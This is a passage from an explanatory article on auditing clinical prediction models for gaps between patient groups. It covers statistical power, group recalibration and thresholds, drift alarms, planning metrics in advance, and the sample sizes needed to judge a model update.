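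A gap can also widen while the worst-served group improves. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard diabetes model with one trained to ignore age. Sensitivity among people over 50 rose from 56% to 78%, but the largest gap between age groups grew from 10 to 22 points. The test included only nine people over 50 with diabetes, so the model improved by finding two more of them. The lower sensitivity among people under 30 came from missing one more patient. With so few patients, the results are weak evidence about either model.

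A hospital should report each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate under both the original and updated models, along with the number of patients used to calculate each rate. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* considers levelling down, or narrowing a gap by worsening results for the better-served group, particularly questionable in medicine. It recommends improving the worst-served group's results instead, for example by collecting better outcome data or additional predictors.

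### What an audit can miss

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true causes of any gap. They used three datasets of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, including race, income and insurance. The results are evidence about auditing methods, not about the size of gaps in real hospitals.

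Many of the groups were too small to audit. With an 80% chance of detection, the smallest gap in sensitivity that a test can find is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the event in the smaller group. At a sensitivity of 70%, this is 18 points with 100 such patients and just under 6 points with 1,000. In the simulated data, the average gap between age groups was 11 points and wasn't statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had so few events that the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the result was no evidence of equal treatment. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting this limit beside every result.

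One study tested group recalibration and group thresholds on patients with different types of insurance. It defined the error-rate gap as the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate. Across 48 datasets, Platt scaling by group improved calibration in 33, but it narrowed the error-rate gap in only 19 and widened it in 28. The average change was close to zero, although the gap at any one hospital might move noticeably in either direction.

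Group thresholds narrowed the error-rate gap in all 48 datasets, from an average of 51 points to 22. The method chose the thresholds to minimise this gap, which makes the reduction less impressive. The study did not measure net benefit, so it doesn't show whether patients would have been better off.

The final test was of an alarm for drift, which adds up how far a gap exceeds its usual level in successive sets of 1,200 patients. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit, which depends on how much the gap fluctuated during a baseline period. At the middle of three settings, it detected 40 of 48 simulated changes and gave 27 false alarms.

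The errors depended much more on chance differences between datasets than on the disease. The study used the same three random seeds, the starting numbers for a simulation, for every disease. All 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, which had the noisiest baseline and therefore the highest alarm limit. A hospital that sets its limit during an unusually quiet or noisy period can expect the alarm to perform differently later, and should recheck the limit when its patients change.

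### Planning the audit before the update

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. A hospital that picks from so many after seeing its results can probably find one that improved, so it should write down its plan, including the metric, beforehand.

The measure should suit the decision. Roy and colleagues would prioritize missed cases for readmission and sepsis alerts, and calibration for estimates of death risk, which doctors may discuss with families. For a recalibration, it makes more sense to judge each group's net benefit and its calibration near the decision threshold, and to report error rates alongside them.

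Even two versions of the same measure can give different results. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on American health records. The gap in the C index between publicly and privately insured patients was 0.104 when they compared patients only within each group, and 0.186 when they also compared patients across groups. Group recalibration with a positive slope can change only the second gap.

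Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates that improved a model's overall performance on validation data. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, between 38% and 64% of the updates were no better on new data. When it was above two points, at most 4% were no better. Sunaryono recommends using different data to choose an update and to judge it, and accepting the update only if the lower end of the interval for its gain exceeds a fixed margin, which is the smallest change that would justify replacing the model. The study did not examine group gaps, but small apparent improvements in a gap deserve at least as much suspicion.

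The groups compared should include patients who lack some of the data. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) added laboratory results to a model of hospital admission and tested it on 78,475 emergency visits. When the model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest risk, it caught only 4.2% of admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained without the new data. The updated model caught more patients overall, and the loss occurred in every race, age, sex and insurance group the researchers checked, so comparing only those groups could have missed it. Separate thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss with almost no drawback.

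That study compared the update with both the old model and a retrained one, which separated the effect of the laboratory results from the effect of newer training data. For an ordinary recalibration, the main comparison should be with the model in use. It's also worth keeping the original model for comparison, because a series of small changes can gradually make a model worse.

The number of patients needed in each group depends on the required margin of improvement. Suppose a model's average prediction for one group is 10%, and a hospital proposes a correction that would raise it to 14%. The correction is an improvement if the group's true event rate is above 12%, the midpoint. For it to reduce the average error by at least one percentage point, the true rate must be at least 12.5%. If 13.5% of new patients have the event, the 95% interval with 1,000 patients is about 11.4% to 15.6%, which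 includes rates on both sides of 12.5%. With 5,000 patients it is about 12.6% to 14.4%, just above the threshold. For more complicated updates, Riley and colleagues provide software that estimates how many patients are needed for sufficiently precise predictions in each subgroup.

The hospital can then decide in advance what each result would lead it to do.

| Result in new patients | Action |
|---|---|
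| The whole interval for the group's event rate is above 12.5%, and no other group loses more net benefit than the hospital has agreed to accept | Adopt the correction |
| The interval includes 12.5% | Keep the current model and collect more data, or test a smaller correction on the next set of patients |
| The whole interval is below 12.5%, or another group loses too much net benefit | Reject the correction |
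| After adoption, the whole interval falls below 11.5% | Prepare to restore the old predictions, which are now more accurate by at least one point |

Before restoring the old predictions, the hospital should check that the event rate didn't fall because the correction had brought these patients more treatment.
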